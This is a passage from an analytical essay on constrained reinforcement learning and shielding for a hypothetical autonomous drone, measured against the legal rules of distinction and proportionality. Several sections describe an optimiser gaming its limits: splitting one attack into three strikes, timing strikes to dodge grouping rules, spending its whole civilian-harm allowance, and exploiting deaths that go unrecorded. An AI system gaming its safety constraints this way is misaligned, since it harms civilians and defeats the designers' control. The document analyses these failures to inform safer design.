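So the method does not guarantee that the drone will stay within the limit during training. In the first six rounds of the table, the drone causes an average of 1.05 expected deaths, about twice the limit. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) warns that the Lagrangian method may not suit problems in which safety is crucial during training. This objection is weaker for a weapon trained in a simulator, where nobody dies. Whether the engineers can rely on the policy they finally install matters more.

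### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is designed to keep every policy close to the limit throughout training. At each update, the algorithm solves a small optimisation problem to find the policy change that most improves expected reward while keeping the new policy's predicted cost within $d$ and its difference from the old policy within a set amount $\delta$. Solving this problem also yields a multiplier that acts as a penalty weight, but CPO calculates it from scratch each time rather than carrying it over from the previous update. As Achiam and colleagues point out, the usual Lagrangian update guarantees compliance only once training has converged.

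In the two-option example, CPO could start from a policy that seldom picks C, raise that probability a little at each update and stop at 4/19. Longer missions are harder because a change in the policy also changes which situations the drone gets into later, and the prediction ignores this. The guarantee allows for the resulting error:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

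Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy instead of the old one for one step. If $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ deaths, the bound permits 1.27 deaths above the limit of 0.5 when $\gamma = 0.9$, and 140 above it when $\gamma = 0.99$, which gives later costs much more weight. These are worst cases, and real errors are usually far smaller, but a lawyer could not treat the formula as a guarantee that the weapon stays within 0.5.

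The version that Achiam and colleagues ran is even more approximate. It estimates costs from samples and treats the cost as a linear function of the policy's parameters. If an update overshoots so far that no nearby policy satisfies the constraint, the algorithm ignores the reward and takes a step that only reduces the cost. For extra margin, they usually constrained the cost plus a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

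They tested CPO on simulated robots. In one task the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower safe area, and in the other it collected green apples and had to avoid red bombs. CPO stayed close to the constraint limit throughout. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit in the end but violated it along the way. In the circle task, for example, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update, and then broke the limit because the penalty weight was too low for its new ability. Starting with a penalty weight of 1,000 prevented violations in the simpler tasks, but it could also reduce reward considerably.

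Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, later split each update into two steps, first improving the reward and then moving the policy back to the nearest one within the limit. They report, on average, less than a third of the violations of earlier methods and about 15% more reward.

Achiam and colleagues also compared CPO with fixed penalties. With a penalty weight of 1, the four-legged robot earned a high reward but violated the constraint heavily, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. The usable range also differs between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a sweep of eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. The policy kept more than three quarters of its unpenalised reward up to a weight of 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30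 in the other two. A designer who used a weight of 30 in the environment where the limit was 1 would severely reduce the system's performance.

This is strong evidence that constraints are easier to tune than penalties, but it doesn't settle whether a designer with unlimited time could get the same behaviour from some fixed penalty.

### Behaviour that no fixed weighting singles out

Szepesvári's post gives a small counterexample. A system is in one of two states, left or right, and receives a main reward and a second reward that is constrained to average at least zero. On the left, it can stay and earn 0 on both, or move right and earn +1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. On the right, it can only stay, which earns +1 on both. Only the rewards from the first step count.

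Suppose the system starts on the left three times out of four. If it always moves, the second reward averages −0.5, which breaks the constraint. If it never moves, the constraint holds easily, but the main reward is only 0.25. The best policy is to move with probability 1/3, which brings the second reward to zero and the main reward to 0.5.

No weighted sum of the two rewards singles this policy out. With weight $\lambda$ on the second reward, moving right scores $1 - \lambda$ and staying scores 0, so the system always moves if $\lambda$ is below 1, never moves if it is above 1, and is indifferent at 1. Any single reward has a best policy that involves no chance, so a reward can at most make a randomised policy tie with a predictable one. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier is enough. He compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors, where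 every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play remains safe if the opponent can adapt.

In the drone example, only the constraint can produce a policy that chooses at random whether to attack beside the flats, and it is unclear whether anyone would want that in a weapon. If the designers rule out random choices, the best policy within the limit is to choose B every time, and any fixed penalty between 2.105 and 60 produces the same policy. Szepesvári himself notes that randomised decisions are hard to defend where people expect accountability. An investigator who asks why the drone fired beside the flats on Tuesday and not on Monday would learn only that chance decided it. The constraint's advantage here is 0.84 points per mission, all of it from disproportionate attacks.

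*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a less suspicious example, in which an agent moves between a base and two regions it monitors. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. It can do this by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability, which puts it in each place a third of the time.

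Suppose the agent earns one point for each visit to the base, $\lambda_1$ points for each visit to the first region, and $\lambda_2$ for each visit to the second. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to base whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same score. Patrolling two regions is an ordinary military task, but no fixed set of weights specifies it.

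Adjustable penalty weights do solve the problem for long-run averages. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the agent keeps updating the weights as it operates, and always follows a policy that is best for the current weights, its long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one and its reward comes close to the best possible. The proof assumes that some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that the agent's measurements are right on average. But the agent never arrives at a single good policy, so the engineers cannot stop the updates and keep the current one, just as they could not in the drone's table.

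*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar result for a wider class of goals. It treats the problem as a game between one algorithm that chooses policies and another that sets the rewards. The average of all the policies played approaches the optimum, but the individual policies may not. Designers could store every policy from training and draw one at random for each mission, though Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider storing them all impractical.

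Their own remedy is to include the penalty weight $\lambda$ in what the agent observes. The designers train one policy that can act on any value of $\lambda$, and the agent then updates $\lambda$ in the field to track how far it has fallen short of each requirement. This is sensible for patrol time. If the requirement were a limit on civilian deaths, however, $\lambda$ would fall after every mission that stayed below the limit. In the table's repeating cycle, three or four lawful attacks in the field lower $\lambda$ enough for the drone to fire beside the flats again. The drone would also have to measure civilian deaths reliably during a war, whereas a patrolling robot only needs to know where it is.

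### A penalty on the running total

The counterexamples all use penalties that depend only on the present situation. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds to the state a running total of whatever the constraint limits. For a drone with several missiles, this would be the number of deaths expected from the shots it had already fired on this mission. The designers subtract nothing from the reward while the total stays within the limit, but if it goes over, they subtract $\lambda$ times the whole total.

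With this arrangement a large enough fixed penalty does secure compliance. If $\lambda$ is infinite, every mission that can occur under the best policy stays within the limit. A finite penalty is enough to keep the average within it, provided that

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\Psi^* - \overline{\Psi}}{\phi^*}$$

Here $\Psi^*$ is the best reward with no limit, and $\overline{\Psi}$ is the best reward of any policy that stays within the limit on every mission. The denominator $\phi^*$ is the allowance minus the most that any policy can use up on missions that stay within the limit.

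For the one-missile drone, $\Psi^*$ is 10, because the drone would always pick C if it had no limit. $\overline{\Psi}$ is 6 and $\phi^*$ is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, so a penalty weight of $(10 - 6)/0.4 = 10$ is guaranteed to be enough. A weight just over 2 would also be enough, since it brings C's score below 6. If C's value rises to 100, the guaranteed weight rises to 235 and the weight needed rises to about 47.

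This is consistent with the counterexamples, because Jiang and colleagues' theorem guarantees a policy that respects the limit, while the counterexamples concern the best such policy. With the penalty on the running total, the drone picks B every time, earning 6 points and giving up the 0.84 that the lottery would add. For anyone who regards the attacks beside the flats as unlawful, this is the better outcome. In the monitoring example, memory can also replace chance. An agent can spend exactly a third of its time in each place by repeating a fixed loop (base, first region twice, base, second region twice), but it has to remember where it is in the loop.

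Jiang and colleagues prove a similar result for a chance constraint, which limits the probability that a mission goes over the total. The required penalty is inversely proportional to the permitted probability.

The practical difficulty is knowing the numerator, the most that breaking the limit could gain. Designers who know it can choose a safe penalty in advance. But if a weapon encounters targets worth more than any in its simulator, the gain may exceed the amount they assumed, and they would have no warning. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues adjusted the penalty during training instead of relying on the formula. They started from an initial value and cut it by 5% whenever all the recent runs were within the limit, down to a set minimum.

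### Strict priority and a limit of zero

A strict priority may be the natural form for distinction. Designers would compare two policies first by how often each attacks civilians or civilian objects, and consider mission reward only if the two tie, so no gain in reward could make up for an extra attack on a civilian house.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which preferences a single reward can represent, and so whether a reward function can express such an ordering. One condition is continuity, which means that if hitting the launcher is better than waiting, and waiting is better than destroying the house, then some gamble between hitting the launcher and destroying the house must be exactly as good as waiting.

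With the numbers used earlier, hitting the launcher scores 5.7 and destroying the house scores −8, so the break-even chance of destroying the house is 42%. Raising the penalty from 20 to 1,000 lowers that chance to about 0.6%. No finite penalty lowers it to the zero that a strict priority requires.

Average constraints violate another of the conditions, independence, which requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. Under an average limit of 0.5 deaths per mission, B is better than C because only C exceeds the limit. But if the drone waits in 80% of missions regardless, choosing C in the other 20% causes an average of 0.4 deaths per mission and earns an average of 2 points, while choosing B earns 1.2. Both are then within the limit, so C is better.

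Skalse and Abate (2023) generalise this result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If a single reward ranks all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several objectives, that rule must be a weighted sum. They conclude that no single reward can express strict priority unless the objectives are trivial, equivalent or exactly opposed. Nor can one express maximising one objective subject to a threshold on another, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

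The result concerns the ranking of all policies, and it is much weaker if only the best one matters. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that involves no chance and depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. In the original example, where destroying the house is worth 12, any penalty above 6.3 makes B the best choice. Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because training on a hard problem rarely finds the best policy. Suppose training finds two policies. One never attacks a house but is slow and scores 3 on average. The other hits the launcher in 99 missions out of 100 and destroys the house in the remaining one. With a penalty of 20, the second scores about 5.6, so training keeps it, whereas a strict priority would keep the first.

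*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* and the work of Skalse and Abate show that some goals cannot be expressed as a Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that determine whether a given task can be expressed and, if so, construct a suitable reward. These algorithms require a finite environment that the designers know precisely, which excludes a battlefield.

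A CMDP can come close to strict priority with a second cost that counts attacks on civilian objects and a limit of zero. Since such a count cannot be negative, it averages zero only if the attacks never happen. The house is then off limits whether it is worth 12 points or 12,000, which no single fixed penalty achieves. (The system can only count the attacks it recognises as such, so uncertain identification is a separate difficulty.)

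Some of the guarantees fail when the limit is zero. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' proof needs a policy that stays strictly below the limit, and no policy can make fewer than zero attacks. In Jiang and colleagues' bound, a limit of zero makes $\phi^*$ zero as well, so no finite penalty satisfies the bound. The Lagrangian update can never lower $\lambda$, because the measured cost is never below the limit. It raises $\lambda$ each time the policy attacks a house in the simulator and leaves it unchanged once the attacks stop. The result is an ordinary fixed penalty, large enough to prevent attacks on the houses in the simulator. A planning system that used this penalty in the field would still attack a house if the attack was worth more than the penalty.

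### The same cost measure

The choice between a penalty and a constraint determines which number people set. A military lawyer can judge a limit of 0.5 expected deaths per mission on average more easily than a penalty of three points per death. But if people set the limit, nobody approves the penalty it implies, which can be 2.1 or 49.5 points per death depending on the value of the targets. A fixed limit also fits proportionality awkwardly because it does not rise with the military advantage.

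A constraint and a penalty use the same cost $c$, so both miss any harm that $c$ leaves out. Delay can also weaken a constraint. When the damage assessment arrives twenty steps after the attack, CPO discounts the cost as it would a reward, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the two deaths beside the flats count as 0.24. This is below the limit of 0.5, so the drone can pick C in every mission. If the system misses a constant share of deaths, designers can correct for this by lowering the limit or raising the penalty, as long as the drone's choices do not affect what the system registers.

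When some deaths go unrecorded, an average constraint can be worse than a penalty. Suppose that in half of all missions the drone can approach the flats from behind a wall, so that the system records no deaths. The drone picks C in all of those missions, under either a penalty or a constraint. With a fixed penalty weight of 3, it still picks B in the other half, and the true average is 1.05 deaths per mission. Under the constraint, the missions with a wall use none of the allowance, so the drone can use all of it in the others and pick C in 47% of them, compared with 21% if there were no wall in any mission. The true average is then 1.5 deaths per mission, although the recorded average is exactly 0.5.

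## Should the limit bind each attack or the average?

Under a limit of 0.5 deaths per mission on average, the patrol drone fires beside the flats in 4 missions out of 19, and each of those attacks is disproportionate by assumption. The designers could count harm in ways that permit fewer such attacks, or none. They have to decide whether to total the harm over one strike, one mission or a whole campaign, and how to account for chance variation in that total from one mission to the next.

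### Four ways to count

Let $C$ be the total cost of one mission and $d$ the limit.

- An average constraint limits the mean over many missions: $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$.
- A chance constraint limits how often a mission may go over: $\Pr(C > d) \le \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small probability such as 5%.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure best known from finance, is the average over the worst share $\beta$ of missions, for instance the worst tenth. The limit is $\min_\nu \big\{\nu + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, C-\nu)]\big\} \le d$. The best $\nu$ is the cost at which the worst share begins, and the second term adds the average excess above it.
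- An almost-sure constraint holds with certainty: $\Pr(C \le d) = 1$.

The drone has one missile, so each mission contains one attack, which has a cost of 0.1 in the field or 2 beside the flats. The table gives the share of missions in which the best policy fires beside the flats when $d = 0.5$. The last column repeats the calculation for a launcher beside a tower block, where the attack is still worth 10 points but would kill 200 people.

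| Limit of 0.5 on | 2 expected deaths | 200 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| the average | 21% | 0.2% |
| the chance of going over (5%) | 5% | 5% |
| the average of the worst 10% | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| every mission, with certainty | 0% | 0% |

The chance constraint permits the same share of attacks in both columns because it doesn't measure how far a mission exceeds the limit. If the drone had several missiles, it could fire all of them unlawfully in the same 5% of missions, since each mission over the limit counts only once. CVaR does depend on the size of the harm. The almost-sure constraint excludes the attack beside the flats, but only because 2 exceeds the limit of 0.5. With a limit of 2, the drone could carry out that attack in every mission.

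### How hard each limit is to satisfy

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) summarizes what is known about how hard these problems are to solve when the designers have a complete model of the environment. If the policy may choose at random, linear programming can quickly find the best one under an average constraint. Chance and almost-sure constraints are NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Average constraints also become NP-hard if the designers rule out random choices, as they might for accountability. With two or more limits, even finding a non-random policy that meets them all is NP-hard.

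Suppose a drone with many missiles faces a list of launchers, each with a mission value and a number of expected deaths, and must keep the total expected deaths for the mission under a limit. Choosing the most valuable set of launchers is then the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem of filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable set of items.

Approximate answers are easier to find. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a fast approximation for non-random policies under a single average or almost-sure constraint. McMahan's 2025 method also covers chance constraints and combinations of a few limits. It rounds costs to a grid and returns a policy that earns at least as much as the best compliant one, but may exceed the limit by a small amount $\epsilon$. For a chance constraint, the probability of exceeding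 the limit may also be above $\delta$ by $\epsilon$. Designers can compensate by setting the limit slightly lower. With one constraint, halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the worst-case running time by eight, and doubling the number of states multiplies it by 64.

McMahan also tried three methods on the knapsack problem. A textbook algorithm always respected the budget, and his rounding method almost always did. A faster version that used function approximation broke the budget most, though he describes the violations as not too bad. Learning systems with very many states need function approximation, so a drone that flies by camera would need this third kind of method.

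He does not analyse CVaR constraints. But for any fixed $\nu$, a CVaR constraint is an average constraint on a problem whose state includes the running total of harm, so designers can solve that problem for several values of $\nu$ and keep the best result. The computation required grows with the number of possible running totals.

A limit on each strike's forecast harm is much simpler than any of these because it needs no multiplier or running total. In every state, the designers delete the actions whose expected deaths exceed the limit, then maximise reward over the rest.

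### Averaging within an attack and across attacks

Proportionality applies to one attack at a time. The harm and the advantage must come from the same attack (Chatham House, 2018).

Some averaging is legitimate within a single attack. In *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel reports on a 2016 meeting where around 20 experts discussed a building with a 50% chance of containing an enemy commander. Some thought that this chance raises the anticipated advantage, but by less than a confirmed presence would, and that the same reasoning applies to the chance that civilians are inside. An expected number of deaths is therefore a defensible, if rough, measure of the harm from one attack.

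Averaging across attacks has no such basis. Suppose a drone carries out 19 attacks expected to harm nobody and a twentieth expected to kill ten people, which is excessive for its target. The average is 0.5 deaths per attack, exactly at the limit, but the twentieth attack is still unlawful. In the Galić case, prosecutors at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked the judges to assess each shelling and sniping incident separately. According to Gisel, the trial chamber did so for at least one incident, the shelling of a football tournament in Dobrinja. Many soldiers were there, but the majority held that an attack on a crowd of about 200 people, including numerous children, would clearly be expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

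An article in the legal magazine JUSTICE quotes the observation that attacking states generally prefer to assess proportionality over a whole campaign, because attacks that cause little harm can then offset those that cause a lot. A weapon whose limit applies to the average can offset attacks in the same way.

### An allowance gets spent

An average constraint also works like a quota, because the best policy within the limit uses the whole allowance unless no policy, lawful or not, earns more reward. Suppose the best policy $\pi$ left some of the allowance unused, and another policy $\pi'$ earned more. The drone could follow $\pi'$ in a small share of missions and $\pi$ in the rest. Its average reward would rise, and if the share were small enough, its average cost would stay under the limit, so $\pi$ would not be the best policy.

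McMahan's method shows where the allowance goes. A planner with allowance $b$ in state $s$ chooses an action $a$ and assigns an allowance $b_{s'}$ to each state $s'$ that might follow. Under an average constraint, these must satisfy

$$c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b_{s'} \le b$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching $s'$. The planner can give a small harm allowance to situations where harm earns few points and a large one to those where it earns many. Suppose the launcher beside the flats is worth 100 points in one mission out of ten and 10 in the others. The drone then fires beside the flats in all of the valuable missions and uses what remains of the allowance in the ordinary ones. Civilians who live beside valuable targets bear most of the risk, while missions with little expected harm elsewhere keep the average within the limit.

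A limit on each strike prevents these transfers, but it does not penalise harm below the limit. Suppose the limit is two expected deaths per strike, and waiting one minute for the street to empty would lower the drone's score by a tenth of a point. The drone then scores higher by firing at once and killing 1.9 people on average. Under the duty in Article 57 to minimise harm, an attacker who could wait that minute would have to do so. Designers who use a limit therefore still need a penalty on the harm below it.

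### Small risks add up

A weapon may respect a chance constraint on every attack and still be likely to make a mistake over a campaign. If it is 99% sure of its target each time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong target in 100 attacks is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

To keep that chance to 1%, the designers would have to limit the probability of error in each attack to about 0.01%.

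Independence is a strong assumption, since every attack relies on the same sensors and the same classifier. At the opposite extreme, there would be a 1% chance that something about the theatre misleads the classifier in every attack, and otherwise it would make no errors. The expected number of wrong targets in 100 attacks is still one, but the chance of at least one falls from 63% to 1%. A chance constraint on the campaign would therefore favour this weapon, although it might hit 100 wrong targets in a row. CVaR separates the two cases because, in the worst 1% of campaigns, the weapon with independent errors hits between four and five wrong targets on average, while the other hits 100.

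Under the Rendulic Rule, attacking the wrong target is not in itself a breach of distinction. But a commander who authorizes a weapon to make 100 attacks, each with 99% confidence in the target, knows beforehand that at least one mistake is more likely than not.

### Splitting one attack into three

A drone can get around a limit on each strike by splitting one attack into several, which doesn't work against an average constraint on the whole mission. Suppose the limit is two expected deaths per strike and destroying an enemy compound is worth 12 points. One large bomb would destroy it but kill six civilians on average, which we assume is excessive, so the limit blocks it. The drone can instead destroy the compound with three small missiles, each expected to kill two civilians. Each strike is within the limit, but the expected death toll is still six. If the extra strikes take four minutes,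 the delay only reduces the reward from 12 points to 11.6, so training still favours splitting the attack.

Splitting an attack into smaller strikes can also be a real precaution, but only if it lowers the total expected harm. Smaller warheads may do less damage, and residents may escape after the first strike.

Measuring the average per strike creates the opposite problem. A drone that has killed two people beside the flats can lower its average to 0.5 deaths per strike by firing three more missiles at minor military targets in the desert.

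### The "attack as a whole"

Lawyers similarly disagree about where one attack ends and the next begins. Gaudreau (2003), in *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions*, lists ten states that declared, when they ratified Additional Protocol I, that they understand military advantage as the advantage anticipated from "the attack considered as a whole", not only from isolated parts of it. The states are Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and the United Kingdom.

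Some operations make sense only when their attacks are judged together. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies bombed targets in the Pas de Calais so that the Germans would expect the invasion there. Taken alone, those raids brought little military advantage. Under Chatham House's test, proportionality is judged over the whole operation if the advantage of one strike depends on other acts, and over the single strike otherwise. Raids on several anti-aircraft sites, for example, can count as one attack if destroying one site is of little use while the others survive.

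By this test the three missiles form a single attack on the compound, and the harm to weigh is six deaths. But the states' declarations mention only advantage, not harm. A weapon that credited each missile with the value of the whole compound but counted only that missile's two deaths would make each strike look three times as favourable as the operation was. Chatham House therefore insists on assessing advantage and harm over the same attack.

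The permissible size of the frame is less clear. *Reflections on "Incidental Harm" (2018)* overstates the agreement that it is neither a single strike nor a whole military campaign, since Gisel cites one author who does use the whole campaign. The experts at the 2016 meeting thought the frame had to be a finite operation with defined limits. Some warned against counting the advantage of winning the war, because it would seem to outweigh any amount of civilian harm.

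The law on harm that accumulates over many lawful attacks is also disputed. In the Kupreškić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that a series of attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might become unlawful because of their cumulative harm. Chatham House finds little, if any, support for this, though repeated heavy harm may show that the attacker was neglecting precautions. Lubell and Cohen (2020), in *Strategic Proportionality*, argue that the gap is serious because every attack can be proportionate while total deaths become intolerable. They propose that states develop a law requiring a continuing comparison of overall harm with a war's strategic aims, but don't claim that such a law is already in force. Until states develop one, a cap on a weapon's total harm is a policy choice that can add to the limits on individual attacks but cannot replace them.

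### Choosing a unit for an autonomous weapon

Distinction applies to each strike. Chatham House notes that even when several strikes form one attack for proportionality, every part that is itself an attack must be directed at a military objective. A limit of zero on each strike therefore fits, and nothing done elsewhere in the operation can compensate for a breach. The proportionality limit has to cover a group of connected strikes, so the weapon must keep a running total for the group. This brings back the knapsack problem, though on a small scale if there are only a few strikes.

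There is disagreement over how large a group of engagements a single activation can cover. Kwik (2024), in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, points out that if every shot is an attack and commanders must assess each one, autonomous weapons cannot be used lawfully. If every activation is one attack, one assessment by a commander could cover a great deal of autonomous fighting. In an example from a summary by the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, the same firing counts as 13 attacks if each shot is counted or 8 if each target is. Kwik prefers a middle course that groups engagements close together in time and space. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) wants a treaty to limit the duration, scale and geographic scope of autonomous weapons' operations, which would also leave less room for disagreement about how to group engagements.

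Closeness in time and space is easy for a machine to measure, but an optimiser can exploit it. Suppose the designers treat strikes as one attack if they occur within ten minutes and 500 metres of each other. The drone can then wait eleven minutes between missiles, which loses it 2.2 points in total, and still earn 9.8 for the compound. The dependence test would still count the strikes as one attack, since the third missile is worth firing only because of the first two. But to apply this test, the weapon would need a model of why each strike is worth carrying out.

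## What does checking each action before it happens add?

Designers can enforce a limit on a single strike by removing every action whose forecast harm is too high. But some breaches only become visible after the action is taken. Suppose the patrol drone's missile takes 20 seconds to reach its target and cannot change course. The rule is that it must never land within 50 metres of a civilian vehicle. The street may be empty when the drone fires, but if a bus turns onto the street ten seconds later, the drone can no longer obey the rule.

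A shield is a component that blocks or replaces actions that could lead to such a breach. It does not assign the breach a penalty that a valuable target could outweigh, and it keeps working when the drone operates outside the simulator.

### How designers build a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to attach a shield to a learning system. The designers must supply a rule and a simplified model of the environment.

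They write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". For instance, $X$ means "at the next step" and $G$ means "at every step". The rule about the missile becomes

$$G\,\neg(\text{impact} \wedge \text{vehicle within 50 m})$$

The method covers rules that, if broken, are always broken at a specific moment. It does not cover "The drone must eventually return to base", because a drone that has been away for a long time might still come back.

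The model sorts situations under a limited number of labels, such as the distance from the target to the nearest civilian vehicle, and specifies how the labels can change. It needs no probabilities and can be very coarse, but it must allow for everything that can happen in reality. For example, it might let civilian vehicles move at up to 15 metres per second.

A computer then treats the problem as a game between the drone and its environment, and solves it before training starts:

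1. It combines the rule and the model into a set of positions. In each turn the environment picks any label the model allows, and the drone picks an action.
2. It marks every position in which the rule is already broken as lost.
3. It also marks a position as lost if the environment can pick a label after which every action leads to a lost position. It repeats this step until it finds no more of them.
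4. The positions that remain form the winning region $W$, from which the drone can always avoid a breach.

In position $g$, after observing label $l$, the shield permits the actions

$$\{a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\}$$

where $\delta$ gives the next position. A vehicle can cover 300 metres while the missile is in the air, so the shield permits firing only if the nearest one is more than 350 metres from the target. A check that considered only the present would let the drone fire with a bus 100 metres away.

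Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to two litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 positions, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, although an overflow is still several seconds away.

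The shield can go before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. The learner can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

When the shield replaces an action, the designers can either penalize the learner for the unsafe choice or credit that choice with whatever reward the replacement earned. With the second option, the learner may go on choosing unlawful attacks indefinitely, because the shield replaces each one with something harmless. Even a penalty doesn't guarantee that unsafe choices disappear from the final policy. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training in both cases, and a drone whose shield failed in combat might have no other restraint. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*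 (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows more generally that learning rules differ in whether the policies they produce take account of a check on their actions.

### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system can break the rule only after the environment has done something the model excludes. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the drone could no longer rule out a breach afterward, whatever it did. Both results hold from the first step of training, regardless of how good the policy is.

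For distinction, checking each action is a large improvement over penalties and average constraints. If the drone correctly labels the launcher crew's family house as civilian, the check blocks an attack on it, however high the mission value and however well the drone behaves elsewhere.

But the proof depends on the model being accurate. If a motorcycle can travel at 25 metres per second, it covers 500 metres while the missile is in the air, and a margin of 350 metres is too small. The published construction also counts any departure from the model as a win for the system, since the designers promised correct behaviour only in environments that fit the model. After that, every action leads to a "winning" position, so the shield permits all of them. A weapon's designers would instead want it to hold fire by default when observations contradict the model.

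Wrong labels are harder to deal with because every observation may still fit the model. When the drone approaches the school yard from behind the wall and its camera counts no bystanders, a shield that enforces the limit of two lets it fire. The labels the shield received all satisfy the rule, so a shield that interferes as little as possible must allow this approach.

The designers could add a rule that the drone may fire only if its camera has had a clear view of the whole danger area for the last ten seconds. Temporal logic can express this rule easily, but the drone would need a reliable label for "clear view", and training would favour any approach on which the view was wrongly labelled clear.

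This problem did not arise in the experiments. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in small grid worlds, on a simulated car, on the water tank and in the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded learners also learned faster in most of the tests. In *Seaquest*, the learner saw only the screen, but the shield received the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, so its labels were correct by construction. A drone over a battlefield has no such source for the number of civilians in a building.

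### When the probabilities are unknown

A shield that rules out every conceivable breach may never let a weapon fire, since there is nearly always a small chance that a civilian will walk into the blast area. A probabilistic shield instead keeps the chance of a breach below a threshold, but this usually requires knowing the probabilities exactly.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove that requirement. They run a simulator many times, record what follows each action, and estimate an interval for each probability instead of a single value. The shield then assumes the worst values within those intervals.

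Suppose the designers simulate a shot 100 times and no civilian ever enters the blast area. A single estimate would put the risk at zero. The standard 95% interval the method uses runs from zero to

$$1 - 0.025^{1/100} \approx 3.6\%$$

After 1,000 clean trials, the upper end of the interval falls to about 0.37%. With a threshold of 1%, the shield would block the shot after 100 clean trials but permit it after 1,000. A full model contains many such probabilities, and the designers want all the intervals to be right at once. For 10,000 probabilities and the same overall confidence, the upper end after 1,000 clean trials is about 1.3%, so the shield would still block the shot.

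During a mission the shield tracks a "violation budget", the probability of a breach that is still permitted. Suppose the drone has 1% left and is about to enter a district where the data give a 40% to 50% chance of a crowded market and otherwise an empty street. If it accepts no risk in the empty street, it can accept a 2% risk in the market, because even at a 50% chance of finding the market, the overall risk is 1%. If more data narrowed the range to 40% to 42%, it could accept a risk of about 2.4% in the market.

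Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows respects the threshold. In the idealised case, the shield also allows every policy that respects the threshold under the worst-case probabilities, so it rules out no more than the threshold requires. But the drone can still use the whole 1% wherever risks earn the most points, as it can under an average constraint.

The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built on single estimates often missed the required safety level when samples were few. The robust shields met it but earned less reward, and in some cases there were too few samples to build one. These results show that allowing for uncertainty about probabilities matters. The tests don't cover uncertainty about whether objects or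 situations are labeled correctly, because the method takes the labels as given. Its statistical guarantee also applies to a real battlefield only as far as the simulator resembles one.

### When an assumption turns out to be false

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, deal with models that prove wrong during operation. The designers write down what they assume about the environment and what the system guarantees if those assumptions hold. When a monitor detects a violated assumption, the program pauses normal operation and rewrites the assumptions to fit what happened. If no shield can then keep all the guarantees, the program weakens some of them too.

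One test uses a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original assumption is that high water and methane never occur together, but after training, the researchers made them do so. The program then changed the first rule to require the pump to run in high water only if there was no methane. The table compares this shield with two constraint methods and with a fixed shield, which lets the learner's action through when no action satisfies both rules.

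| Method | Success in training | Success after the change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
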